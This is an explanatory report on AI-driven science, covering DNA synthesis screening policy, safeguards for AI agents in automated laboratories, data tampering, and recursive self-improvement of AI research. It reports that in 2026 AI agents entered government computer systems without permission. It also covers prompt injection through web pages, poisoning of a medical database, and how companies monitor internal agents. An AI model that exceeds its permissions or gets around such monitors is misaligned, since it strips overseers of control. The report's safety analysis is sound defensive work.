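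People have to review the flagged orders because most alarms are false. If ten orders in 100,000 are dangerous, and the software flags all ten along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff have to investigate about 1,010 orders, of which only about one in 100 is dangerous. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so staff can't tell from the sequence alone whether an order is legitimate.

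Some scientists make DNA in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it from a supplier. The check then has to be built into the machine. This matters especially for autonomous laboratories, where an AI agent could design a sequence and have it made without an outside company seeing it.

### From voluntary advice to a condition of funding

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began as voluntary good practice. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, the industry turned it into its own standards, and the government revised its guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's executive order on AI then led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It required scientists with federal life sciences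 grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace that framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the old requirements as revoked, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the next stage of those requirements to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have had to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

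The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains what it changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards, has the largest role.

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
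|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group, including those who receive the money through another institution |
| Length of DNA screened | Stretches of 200 letters, due to change in October 2026 | Every order of 50 letters or more |
| Choice of software | Left to the supplier | Only programs that NIST has verified |
| Proof of compliance | Mostly suppliers' own statements | Certified suppliers, with NIST testing them and their software |
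| Benchtop machines | Makers should build in screening | A machine must refuse any job that a verified program has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, and the screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole university. The government will phase in the rules until October 2027.

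Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but that some important terms were vague and the minimum length still left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain a risk, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

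The largest gap is private research. A company or individual without federal money may still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen its customers, and NTI notes that such suppliers have little reason to pay for screening. Many large suppliers already screen all their customers, but this protects the public only if a malicious buyer cannot find a supplier that doesn't.

Only Congress can close this gap. There are bipartisan bills in the Senate (S. 3741) and the House (H.R. 10197). The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

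Such a law would have unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a call for compulsory screening in June. Large American DNA companies also want a law that covers the whole market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that they would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. The AI companies have an interest too, since the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than on AI developers, as ChinaTalk observes. Their interest doesn't make screening a bad idea, but screening does not replace safeguards on the models.

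Under a separate policy, the US government stopped funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, in July 2026. The funding ban covers plans to create such an agent from a computer design, but generally not the design work, even if it produces new forms of biological agents, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A group of agencies will monitor what AI makes possible.

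This is a sensible place to draw the line if the danger begins when someone makes the agent, but less so if a published design would save a hostile laboratory years of work. The rule also has the same limit as the screening policy. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) acknowledges that stopping this research everywhere in the United States requires a new law, and it leaves privately funded work for a group of agencies to consider.

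### Britain, the European Union and suppliers elsewhere

DNA is easy to post across borders, so one country's rules have limited effect. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers and their customers to carry out checks but does not require them to. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of the Biotech Act, a wider biotechnology law that needs approval from national governments and the European Parliament.

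*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American screening rules could spread without a treaty. If foreign suppliers must screen in order to sell to American customers, some will probably screen all their orders instead of running two systems. The November policy already gives them some reason to do this, because federally funded American scientists buy a lot of DNA.

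But this gives no incentive to suppliers without American customers. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, and a buyer refused by American companies could look for a less careful supplier elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore wants screening on the agenda of the talks on AI between the United States and China. Agreement on this should be easier than on most issues, since neither country gains much from letting unvetted buyers order dangerous DNA or would have to slow its AI research.

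### Are skill, materials and testing still the main barriers?

Sceptics argue that weapons makers have rarely failed for lack of information. Much laboratory work depends on skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people by releasing it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. DNA screening would not have stopped the sarin attack. For chemical weapons, governments rely mainly on controlling the ingredients.

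The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports the sceptics, since more than nine in ten beginners failed with or without AI, even in an equipped laboratory. It also counts against the sceptics' assumption that beginners find work relying on tacit skill hard. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

Automation is a more direct challenge to the sceptics' argument. Robots can do work that would otherwise require steady hands, and they can repeat a failed step hundreds of times with small changes, which is how people gain much of their skill. If a beginner could send a goal to a laboratory where an AI agent planned the work and robots carried it out, the trial's results would be a poor guide to what that person could achieve.

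Current automated laboratories are far from making these weapons easy to build. The Liverpool robot and Ginkgo's system worked on problems that experts had set up and could measure quickly. Someone developing a biological weapon would also need restricted material, a safe way to handle it and a way to learn how it behaves outside the laboratory. Robots help with the handling but do little about the other two. Governments and well-funded groups can overcome more of these problems, so Anthropic's concern about well-resourced users deserves more weight than the fear of a lone beginner.

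Automation may also replace the barrier of laboratory skill with that of customer checks. A person who rents a robotic laboratory has to identify herself, pay, and leave a record of every instruction, none of which applies to someone working in a garage. But the need for skill protects the public without anyone having to enforce it, because skill takes years to acquire whatever the law requires, while customer checks work only if the laboratory carries them out properly every time.

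Neither barrier stops an expert with legitimate access. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra argues for several layers of protection. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or caused by an expert or a beginner.

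### Should biological data and models stay open?

Open publication makes the problem harder because it has also produced much of the progress governments want, including AlphaFold. Open data also lets other scientists find mistakes. But the genomes of many dangerous viruses are public too, and a company that lets people download a model cannot take it back or control how they use it. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI companies rely more on open models, so safeguards inside a model are harder to enforce there.

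Developers can leave some data out of a model's training. The team behind Evo, the family of genome models used to design the bacteriophages, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This makes a model less useful for designing such viruses. However, anyone with a copy of the model and the skill to train it further could try to add the missing data, so leaving data out protects better against beginners than against experts.

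Researchers can also restrict sensitive results to people who identify themselves and explain why they need access. They did this with some of the data and methods from the 2025 screening study, after giving software makers time to fix their products. Screening companies could then test their programs without the material becoming public.

Restricting all biological data would do far more harm than good, since most of it is of no use to a weapons maker. A narrower rule might cover only new measurements of what makes a human virus more dangerous. A design tool could learn from these measurements, and few scientists need them. Officials would have to decide whether to restrict a dataset before it is published, because withdrawing it later would not remove existing copies.

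## What can go wrong when AI agents run laboratories and research computers?

An AI agent can do harm in a laboratory even when everyone who uses it means well. It might order an unsafe experiment, corrupt a shared dataset or enter a computer system it has no permission to use. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of these agents by whether the user intended harm, which scientific field the agent works in, and what it affects outside the laboratory (nature, human health, or society and the economy). If an agent released a toxic gas while looking for a better battery solvent, the release would count as an unintended consequence, a chemical risk and a threat to human health.

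Which safeguards can work depends on whether the user intends harm. A filter that refuses malicious requests may stop some deliberate misuse, but it won't help when a chemist makes an ordinary request and the agent chooses a dangerous way to carry it out. Tang and colleagues therefore want developers to test what agents do as well as what they write. Some failures are only wasteful. An agent that can't determine whether its task is possible may keep trying, and a thousand chips running this way for a weekend would waste 48,000 chip-hours.

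Tang and colleagues argue that safeguards should come before autonomy. They would start agents on well-understood, low-risk tasks and give them more freedom only as the agents met safety targets. They would also certify developers and license users, much as governments do with cars and drivers. They concede that thorough checks slow the work down. They did not test their concerns on working systems, so their article describes what could go wrong but gives no evidence of how often it does. Autonomy can also make a laboratory safer, since a robot can handle a toxic chemical while the chemist stays in another room.

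### Do the models recognise danger?

Language models are better at answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety than at identifying hazards in a described scenario. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models. The best, GPT-4o, answered about 87 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70 per cent when asked to list the hazards in a written scenario. The models averaged 70 per cent at naming common hazards and 53 per cent at spotting ways to operate equipment wrongly, a skill that matters more for an agent that operates the equipment.

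Those models are now old, and *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) gave newer ones a harder test, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. For each of 164 tasks, the model had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do, which in the most dangerous cases meant refusing.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Overall safety score | Correct in high-risk scenes |
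|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 72.1% |

The overall score somewhat understates the models' ability, because they lose marks for naming hazards that the experts had not listed. GPT-5.2 found 70 per cent of the experts' unsafe factors, but fewer than half of the factors it named were on their list. The last column is more worrying, because underestimating a danger can lead to injury, while an extra warning is a nuisance. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in about a third of the high-risk scenes, compared with about one in 18 for trained people.

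None of the models controlled the robot in this test, and AI companies have since released more capable ones. Even so, the gap was wide enough that a laboratory should not rely on the model's judgement as its only safeguard. Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when the instructions left out explicit safety rules.

### A reaction that runs too hot

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to raise the yield of a reaction, meaning the share of starting material that becomes the desired product. The agent tries 60 °C and then 70 °C, and the yield rises. It proposes 80 °C next.

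This reaction gives off heat. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every extra 10 °C, so the heat they produce doubles too. Cooling improves more slowly, in proportion to the difference in temperature between the vessel and the cold water around it. With invented but plausible numbers, the balance looks like this:

| Temperature | Heat from the reaction | Heat the cooling can remove |
|---|---|---|
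| 60 °C | 60 watts | 120 watts |
| 70 °C | 120 watts | 150 watts |
| 80 °C | 240 watts | 180 watts |

At 60 and 70 °C the equipment can hold the temperature steady. At 80 °C the mixture heats up faster than the water can cool it, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. Chemists call this thermal runaway, and it can burst a vessel. The agent has had two uneventful runs and a rising yield, so it can't detect the danger from its results.

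A fixed physical limit would stop this run whatever the agent thought of it. In this example the balance tips between 74 and 75 °C, so the laboratory might set the maximum at 72 °C. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for autonomous laboratories, adds a method from control engineering called a control barrier function, which slows a system down as it approaches a limit. For temperature, a simple version of the rule is

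heating rate ≤ *γ* × (*T*max − *T*)

where *T* is the current temperature, *T*max is the limit, and *γ* sets how cautious the controller is. If *γ* is 0.1 per minute and the limit is 72 °C, the mixture may warm by 1 °C a minute at 62 °C but only 0.1 °C a minute at 71 °C. If the agent asks for 3 °C a minute at 62 °C, the controller gives it 1 °C, the nearest permitted value.

The rule works only while the equipment can control the temperature. Above 75 °C, switching off the heater would no longer help, because the reaction would be heating itself. The controller also depends on its thermometer, so a second sensor should be able to shut the process down without going through the agent's software.

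A limit also covers only the variables somebody thought to restrict. An agent that can't go above 72 °C might try to raise the yield by doubling the concentration. At 70 °C, which the controller allows, that could double the heat to 240 watts. The cooling system can remove only 150 watts, so the reaction would run away. Laboratories can add rules for other known dangers. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a way to turn written safety rules into software that blocks actions such as mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach before they happen.

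Human approval could catch both the hotter run and the stronger mixture. In *PUDA* (2026), a system that connects agents to laboratory machines, the agent can draft a plan, explain it and wait for a person's consent before it heats a reactor or applies a voltage. It can't rewrite the code that controls the machines, which people have reviewed in advance. A chemist who saw either plan would probably ask where the heat would go. She is less likely to ask if the request gives only the expected yield, so the agent should also have to show an estimate of the heat.

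A log would record the error, though it would not stop the run. If the vessel burst, investigators could see what the agent had asked for, who had approved it and what the thermometer read. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Logging refused requests is useful even if nothing goes wrong, because it can show whether the agent keeps asking for something unsafe. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes timestamped records that link each command to the measurements that followed, though the system's safety testing on real hardware is unfinished.

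### One person and thousands of runs

Approval becomes a much weaker safeguard as the number of runs grows. Someone who has to approve 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so she soon gets used to saying yes.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a laboratory makes 36,000 runs, about as many as GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots made in their search for a cheaper protein. The laboratory can expect 3.6 dangerous requests on average. A careful reviewer who catches 95 per cent of them would miss about one in every five or six projects of that size, while a hurried reviewer who catches half would miss 1.8 per project. At the same rate, a chemist who ran 500 experiments a year by hand would reach one dangerous request every 20 years on average.

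Reviewers may also trust the agent too much. When Zhou and colleagues surveyed graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 30 per cent rated their trust in language models' suggestions at three or more out of five. Le Cong, a biologist at Stanford who develops AI for gene editing, told GEN that people are connecting AI to important decisions without understanding the risks.

A person can instead approve the limits of a whole series of experiments once and let the agent work within them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried this at the University of Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their agent studied 28 samples from a reaction that makes a dye, using an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its molecules. The agent first drafted the limits, including the permitted samples and the number of injections into the instrument. A researcher approved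 them and separately gave the agent permission to act. The agent could send requests to the instrument only through software that checked them, and the researcher could stop everything at any time.

The checks worked in at least one simple case. The agent sent a request to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission, and the software blocked it. The agent later noticed two samples that had probably not transferred properly, and its ranking of the chemicals matched a conventional analysis.

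But about 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went directly into the plan's record, outside the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The change was harmless, but the same shortcut would be dangerous if the number were a temperature. A limit that people can change by editing a record protects a laboratory less than one built into the equipment.

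The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The system was designed to work this way so that people wouldn't have to approve every measurement. The trial was fairly safe because the agent chose only what to measure, and a bad choice would have wasted some time and a little of the sample. If an agent were heating reactors through the night, safety would depend almost entirely on the fixed limits.

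For riskier experiments, a laboratory could send only unusual requests to a human reviewer. If 20 of the day's 1,000 requests went beyond conditions the laboratory had already tested, she would have 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She would be relying on software to pick the right 20, so she should also check a few of the others at random.

### Agents that go where nobody sent them

All of these safeguards depend on the agent using the route its designers gave it. In 2026, agents from several AI companies accessed external computer systems without permission, including US and Australian government sites. Some did so during the companies' own tests or training, without being asked to attack anyone.

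These incidents matter for national programmes because a laboratory agent also has a goal, a set of tools and often a network connection. An agent looking for measurements of an electrolyte might try to get past a login page to reach the data. The Genesis Mission connects AI companies' models to supercomputers, scientific records and machines. An agent that exceeds its permissions may read or damage files, as it could in an ordinary office, but at a national laboratory it might also change the settings of an accelerator. The incidents show that developers can't assume an agent will stay within its task, though they don't show how often a laboratory agent would go beyond it.

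Agents need their own limits even when the platform vets its users, because an honest scientist with every necessary clearance can still have an agent that goes too far. Laboratories can give the agent a separate account that has access to one project and expires when the project ends, and keep the controls of dangerous equipment on a network the agent can't reach. In the Toronto system, the agent works within the permissions of the researcher using it, so it can't open another group's project for her.

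Scientists also want agents to search the web, which makes isolation harder. One solution is to split the work between two agents. The first could collect papers online but have no connection to the instruments, while the second ran the instruments without internet access. People or simple programs would have to check what passed between them, since a web page might contain false measurements or text that the second agent would treat as an instruction. According to GEN, Cong suggests that a small, specialised model is sometimes a better choice than a large frontier model. It may also be safer, because a program that only selects temperatures needs neither web access nor the ability to write code.

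These restrictions make a common platform less useful, because each one slows down searches that draw on several laboratories. The added safety is probably worth the delay for accelerators and reactors, but less clearly so for a public database of crystal structures.

### Stolen data and altered data

A common platform is also an attractive target for thieves, because breaking into one system may give them data that they would once have had to steal from many laboratories. Agents can also leak data without a theft, for example by sending confidential measurements to an outside service for analysis. Tang and colleagues list private patient records and companies' unpublished research among the information at risk. The Genesis platform could hold both, and one of its challenges combines veterans' health records with genetic data.

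Altered data could do more lasting damage than stolen data, because the change may go unnoticed. Suppose someone lowers the recorded voltage of one family of battery materials by 5 per cent. A model trained on those records would underrate the family and stop recommending it. Chemists would then never make the materials, so no experiment would reveal the error. An agent could cause the same damage by accident if it saved measurements in the wrong units. Tang and colleagues point to research in which malicious papers written by language models corrupted a database of medical knowledge.

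The simplest protection is to let agents read shared data but not change it. Institutions can also keep the original files and publish a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A fingerprint can't show that the original data was right, so someone has to repeat some of the measurements.

How well that works depends on how many records are wrong. If someone had altered 1 per cent of 100,000 records, remeasuring 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

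1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If they had altered only ten records, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Random checks are therefore likely to catch widespread errors but miss a small, targeted change. A laboratory would have to repeat the most important measurements before relying on them.

Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, says the Department of Energy has been testing its defences from the start. He told FedScoop in early 2026 that every part of the work has a red team, which attacks the system, and a blue team, which defends it (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). "We’re going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves," he said. The teams simulate attacks by AI, correct the weaknesses they find and try again.

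This is a sound method, but Gil gave no results, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks succeeded or how quickly the teams fixed the problems. He also described defences against attackers, before that year's incidents with companies' own agents became known. The department should also test whether an authorised agent will break rules, by giving it an ordinary scientific task that it could finish faster by doing so.

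### Could dependence on AI become irreversible?

In August 2026, Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that AI for science could reach an "irreversible stage" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The danger he describes would arise even if every agent obeyed its instructions. HK01 reports that he thinks it is a mistake to see AI for science as a research matter with little safety risk.

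He argues that if AI keeps producing results in materials, energy, medicine and engineering that others can reproduce and manufacture at scale, laboratories and companies will build their decisions around it. The systems will be so much more efficient that going back becomes impractical. This could happen without AI being conscious or escaping human control. He wants governments to assess AI for science as a separate category of risk, and to make sure that people keep the right to decide, that someone is always responsible, and that reliance on AI can be reversed.

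Some indirect evidence supports his concern. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists in teams that used AI. If laboratories stop training people to do the work themselves, nobody will be able to take over when a system fails. Competition makes this more likely, because maintaining the old methods costs a laboratory money that its rivals don't spend.

But dependence alone doesn't make a technology irreversible. Scientists already depend on computers and electricity, and few would call this a safety failure. They can also replace one statistics program with another, and research on AI for science has many suppliers. Li Guojie's argument is strongest where there is only one practical system, or where every available system has the same weakness. A country that refused to rely on AI would also give up some benefits, such as possibly finding new drugs sooner.

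The problem is harder if people can no longer understand the results. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes the possibility of "transcendent knowledge", discoveries so complex that no human could verify or control them. A human right to decide would then mean little, because the person deciding would have no basis for disagreeing with the machine. This is speculative, but even an engineer whose AI-designed battery passes every test may be unable to predict how it will fail after ten years.

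*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories, journals and professional societies consider which research tasks they should not automate, even if automating them would be more efficient. It compares this with teaching children to write by hand although typing is faster. A laboratory could test Li Guojie's "way back" for the tasks it does automate by switching the agents off for one week a year and having its staff plan and analyse the experiments. Even if the staff got nothing done that week, the laboratory would lose only about 2 per cent of its annual working time, and it would find out which skills it needed to teach again.

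## What if the research being automated is AI research itself?

Finding a better battery electrolyte does little to help an AI system find the next one, but if it finds a cheaper way to train AI systems, its developers can build a more capable successor for the same money, and that successor may find the next improvement sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Two researchers explain in a July note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that some people apply it to any help AI gives its developers, and others only to systems that improve without people. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring great benefits to science and medicine, but warns that people might be more likely to lose control of it.

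### When would progress speed up?

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and a system that is twice as capable works twice as fast. Let *r* be the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. Each doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the systems doing that research are twice as fast. So each doubling takes

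2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply capability by about 1,000. If the first took six months, the results would be:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 11% less | About 3 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | About 19% more | About 12 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would eventually stop the acceleration. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows, but a thousandfold improvement in 12 years would still be an enormous change.

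The most important omission is computing power. Developers test an idea by training a model with it. An estimate suggests that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A million agents would have to share the same chips. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so capability could stall if the supply of chips stopped growing.

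The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If agents write code well but choose experiments badly, the speed of research will still depend on people. The bottleneck formula applies to the training process too, so any step that AI can't improve limits the overall gain.

Revenue has the opposite effect, because a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips and experiments. The real feedback could therefore be stronger or weaker than you would predict from *r* alone.

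### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Nine economists tried to estimate its current strength without assuming full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call progress self-sustaining if it would accelerate even with no growth in staff or computing. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. Acceleration requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

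(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first quantity plays the same part as *r*. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a value of about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure the third quantity using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate this quantity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second quantity must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

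To find the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with a newer Claude model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

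Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may be adding more per point.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other figures unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be worth only about 4 per cent a point, too little to sustain the feedback under either assumption. The two researchers who wrote the METR note also co-wrote the paper. They call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule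 out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks that can be scored quickly, such as making training code faster, without improving as much at the messier work that most of the economy depends on. Such uneven progress might look like the mathematical results described earlier.

### What the companies measure

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

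OpenAI's researchers use agents a great deal. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But the workday figure measures only running time, so an agent left on for 24 hours counts as three workdays even if it achieves nothing.

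OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more useful, and they show why the word "intern" fits. Agents succeeded more often between January and July, but people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but much more computing had also become available, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep pace with these figures.

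Anthropic measures AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

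Claude's 26 per cent share of the work could make research more or less than 26 per cent faster. If Claude had finished that share instantly and changed nothing else, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 35 per cent. If people spent a long time correcting its work, the gain would be smaller. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, which describe what people and agents did but not how long the work would have taken without AI.

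The company also published figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked each action before it happened and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the computing for research done by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that helped safety and capability equally.

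All these numbers come from companies that sell the systems and, in the case of Anthropic and OpenAI, also ask governments to take the risks seriously. Either motive could lead them to emphasise fast progress. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of the subject as depending almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

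One of the few independent tests uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4 per cent. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions.

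The contest gives agents a clear score, which usually helps them, but people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and picks the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent could cause a short burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out. Newer models can probably make harder improvements, but the two AI papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues failed for a different reason, which was poor judgement about what to test.

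### What do government science programmes have to do with it?

Trump called for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" in the order that created the Genesis Mission. "Development" could include AI research, but most of the projects described so far are about using AI.

| Programme | Work on AI itself | Use of AI in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientific foundation models, agents and computers to run them | Particle accelerators, rare-earth chemistry, RNA structures |
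| China | Grants for AI methods, Beijing's work on basic theory and general scientific models | Autonomous laboratories, materials, crop breeding |
| European Union | The "Science for AI" part of RAISE | Networks for scientists who use AI |

The European project is the most explicit about advancing AI. Under the European Commission's *Apply AI* call, leading AI institutes will form a network to work on fundamental questions, with a five-year research agenda and jointly supervised doctoral students. The call funds people to do AI research but does not require them to automate it. In China, the academy's "intelligent scientist" systems could in principle study AI as well as chemistry, but AI is not one of the six fields in Beijing's plan.

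These programmes could still strengthen the feedback indirectly. An agent that can plan a month of accelerator experiments has skills useful for planning AI experiments too. Better chips or cheaper electricity would ease the shortage of computing power. Companies that lend their models to Genesis may learn about the models' failures from national laboratories. Kratsios hopes for something similar when he says the mission will test new AI methods. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already automating their own research, and would almost certainly continue without these programmes.

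Public laboratories may have more influence on how useful an acceleration in AI research turns out to be. If AI improved mainly at tasks that a computer can check, the laboratories' robots and instruments could help extend the gains to materials and medicine. The laboratories would also receive more capable agents more often, and would have less time to test each one before connecting it to a reactor or a particle accelerator.

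### The employees' letter and the government's answer

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

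The signatories want the option of slowing down later, but the letter "doesn't call for a stop or a pause", as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. thezvi, who counted 1,224 signatures in the newsletter *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and would go somewhat further. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than the letter, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for compulsory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

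The signatories' reasoning matches the race model described earlier, in which an agreement that everyone can check achieves far more than one careful team. The letter doesn't specify the tools, and OpenAI's experience shows why they would be hard to design. In August the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, over concerns about its potential use in cyberattacks. Over the following week, OpenAI's computing for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. A limit on one model may therefore barely slow research, so a pacing agreement would probably have to cover a company's total computing or particular kinds of work.

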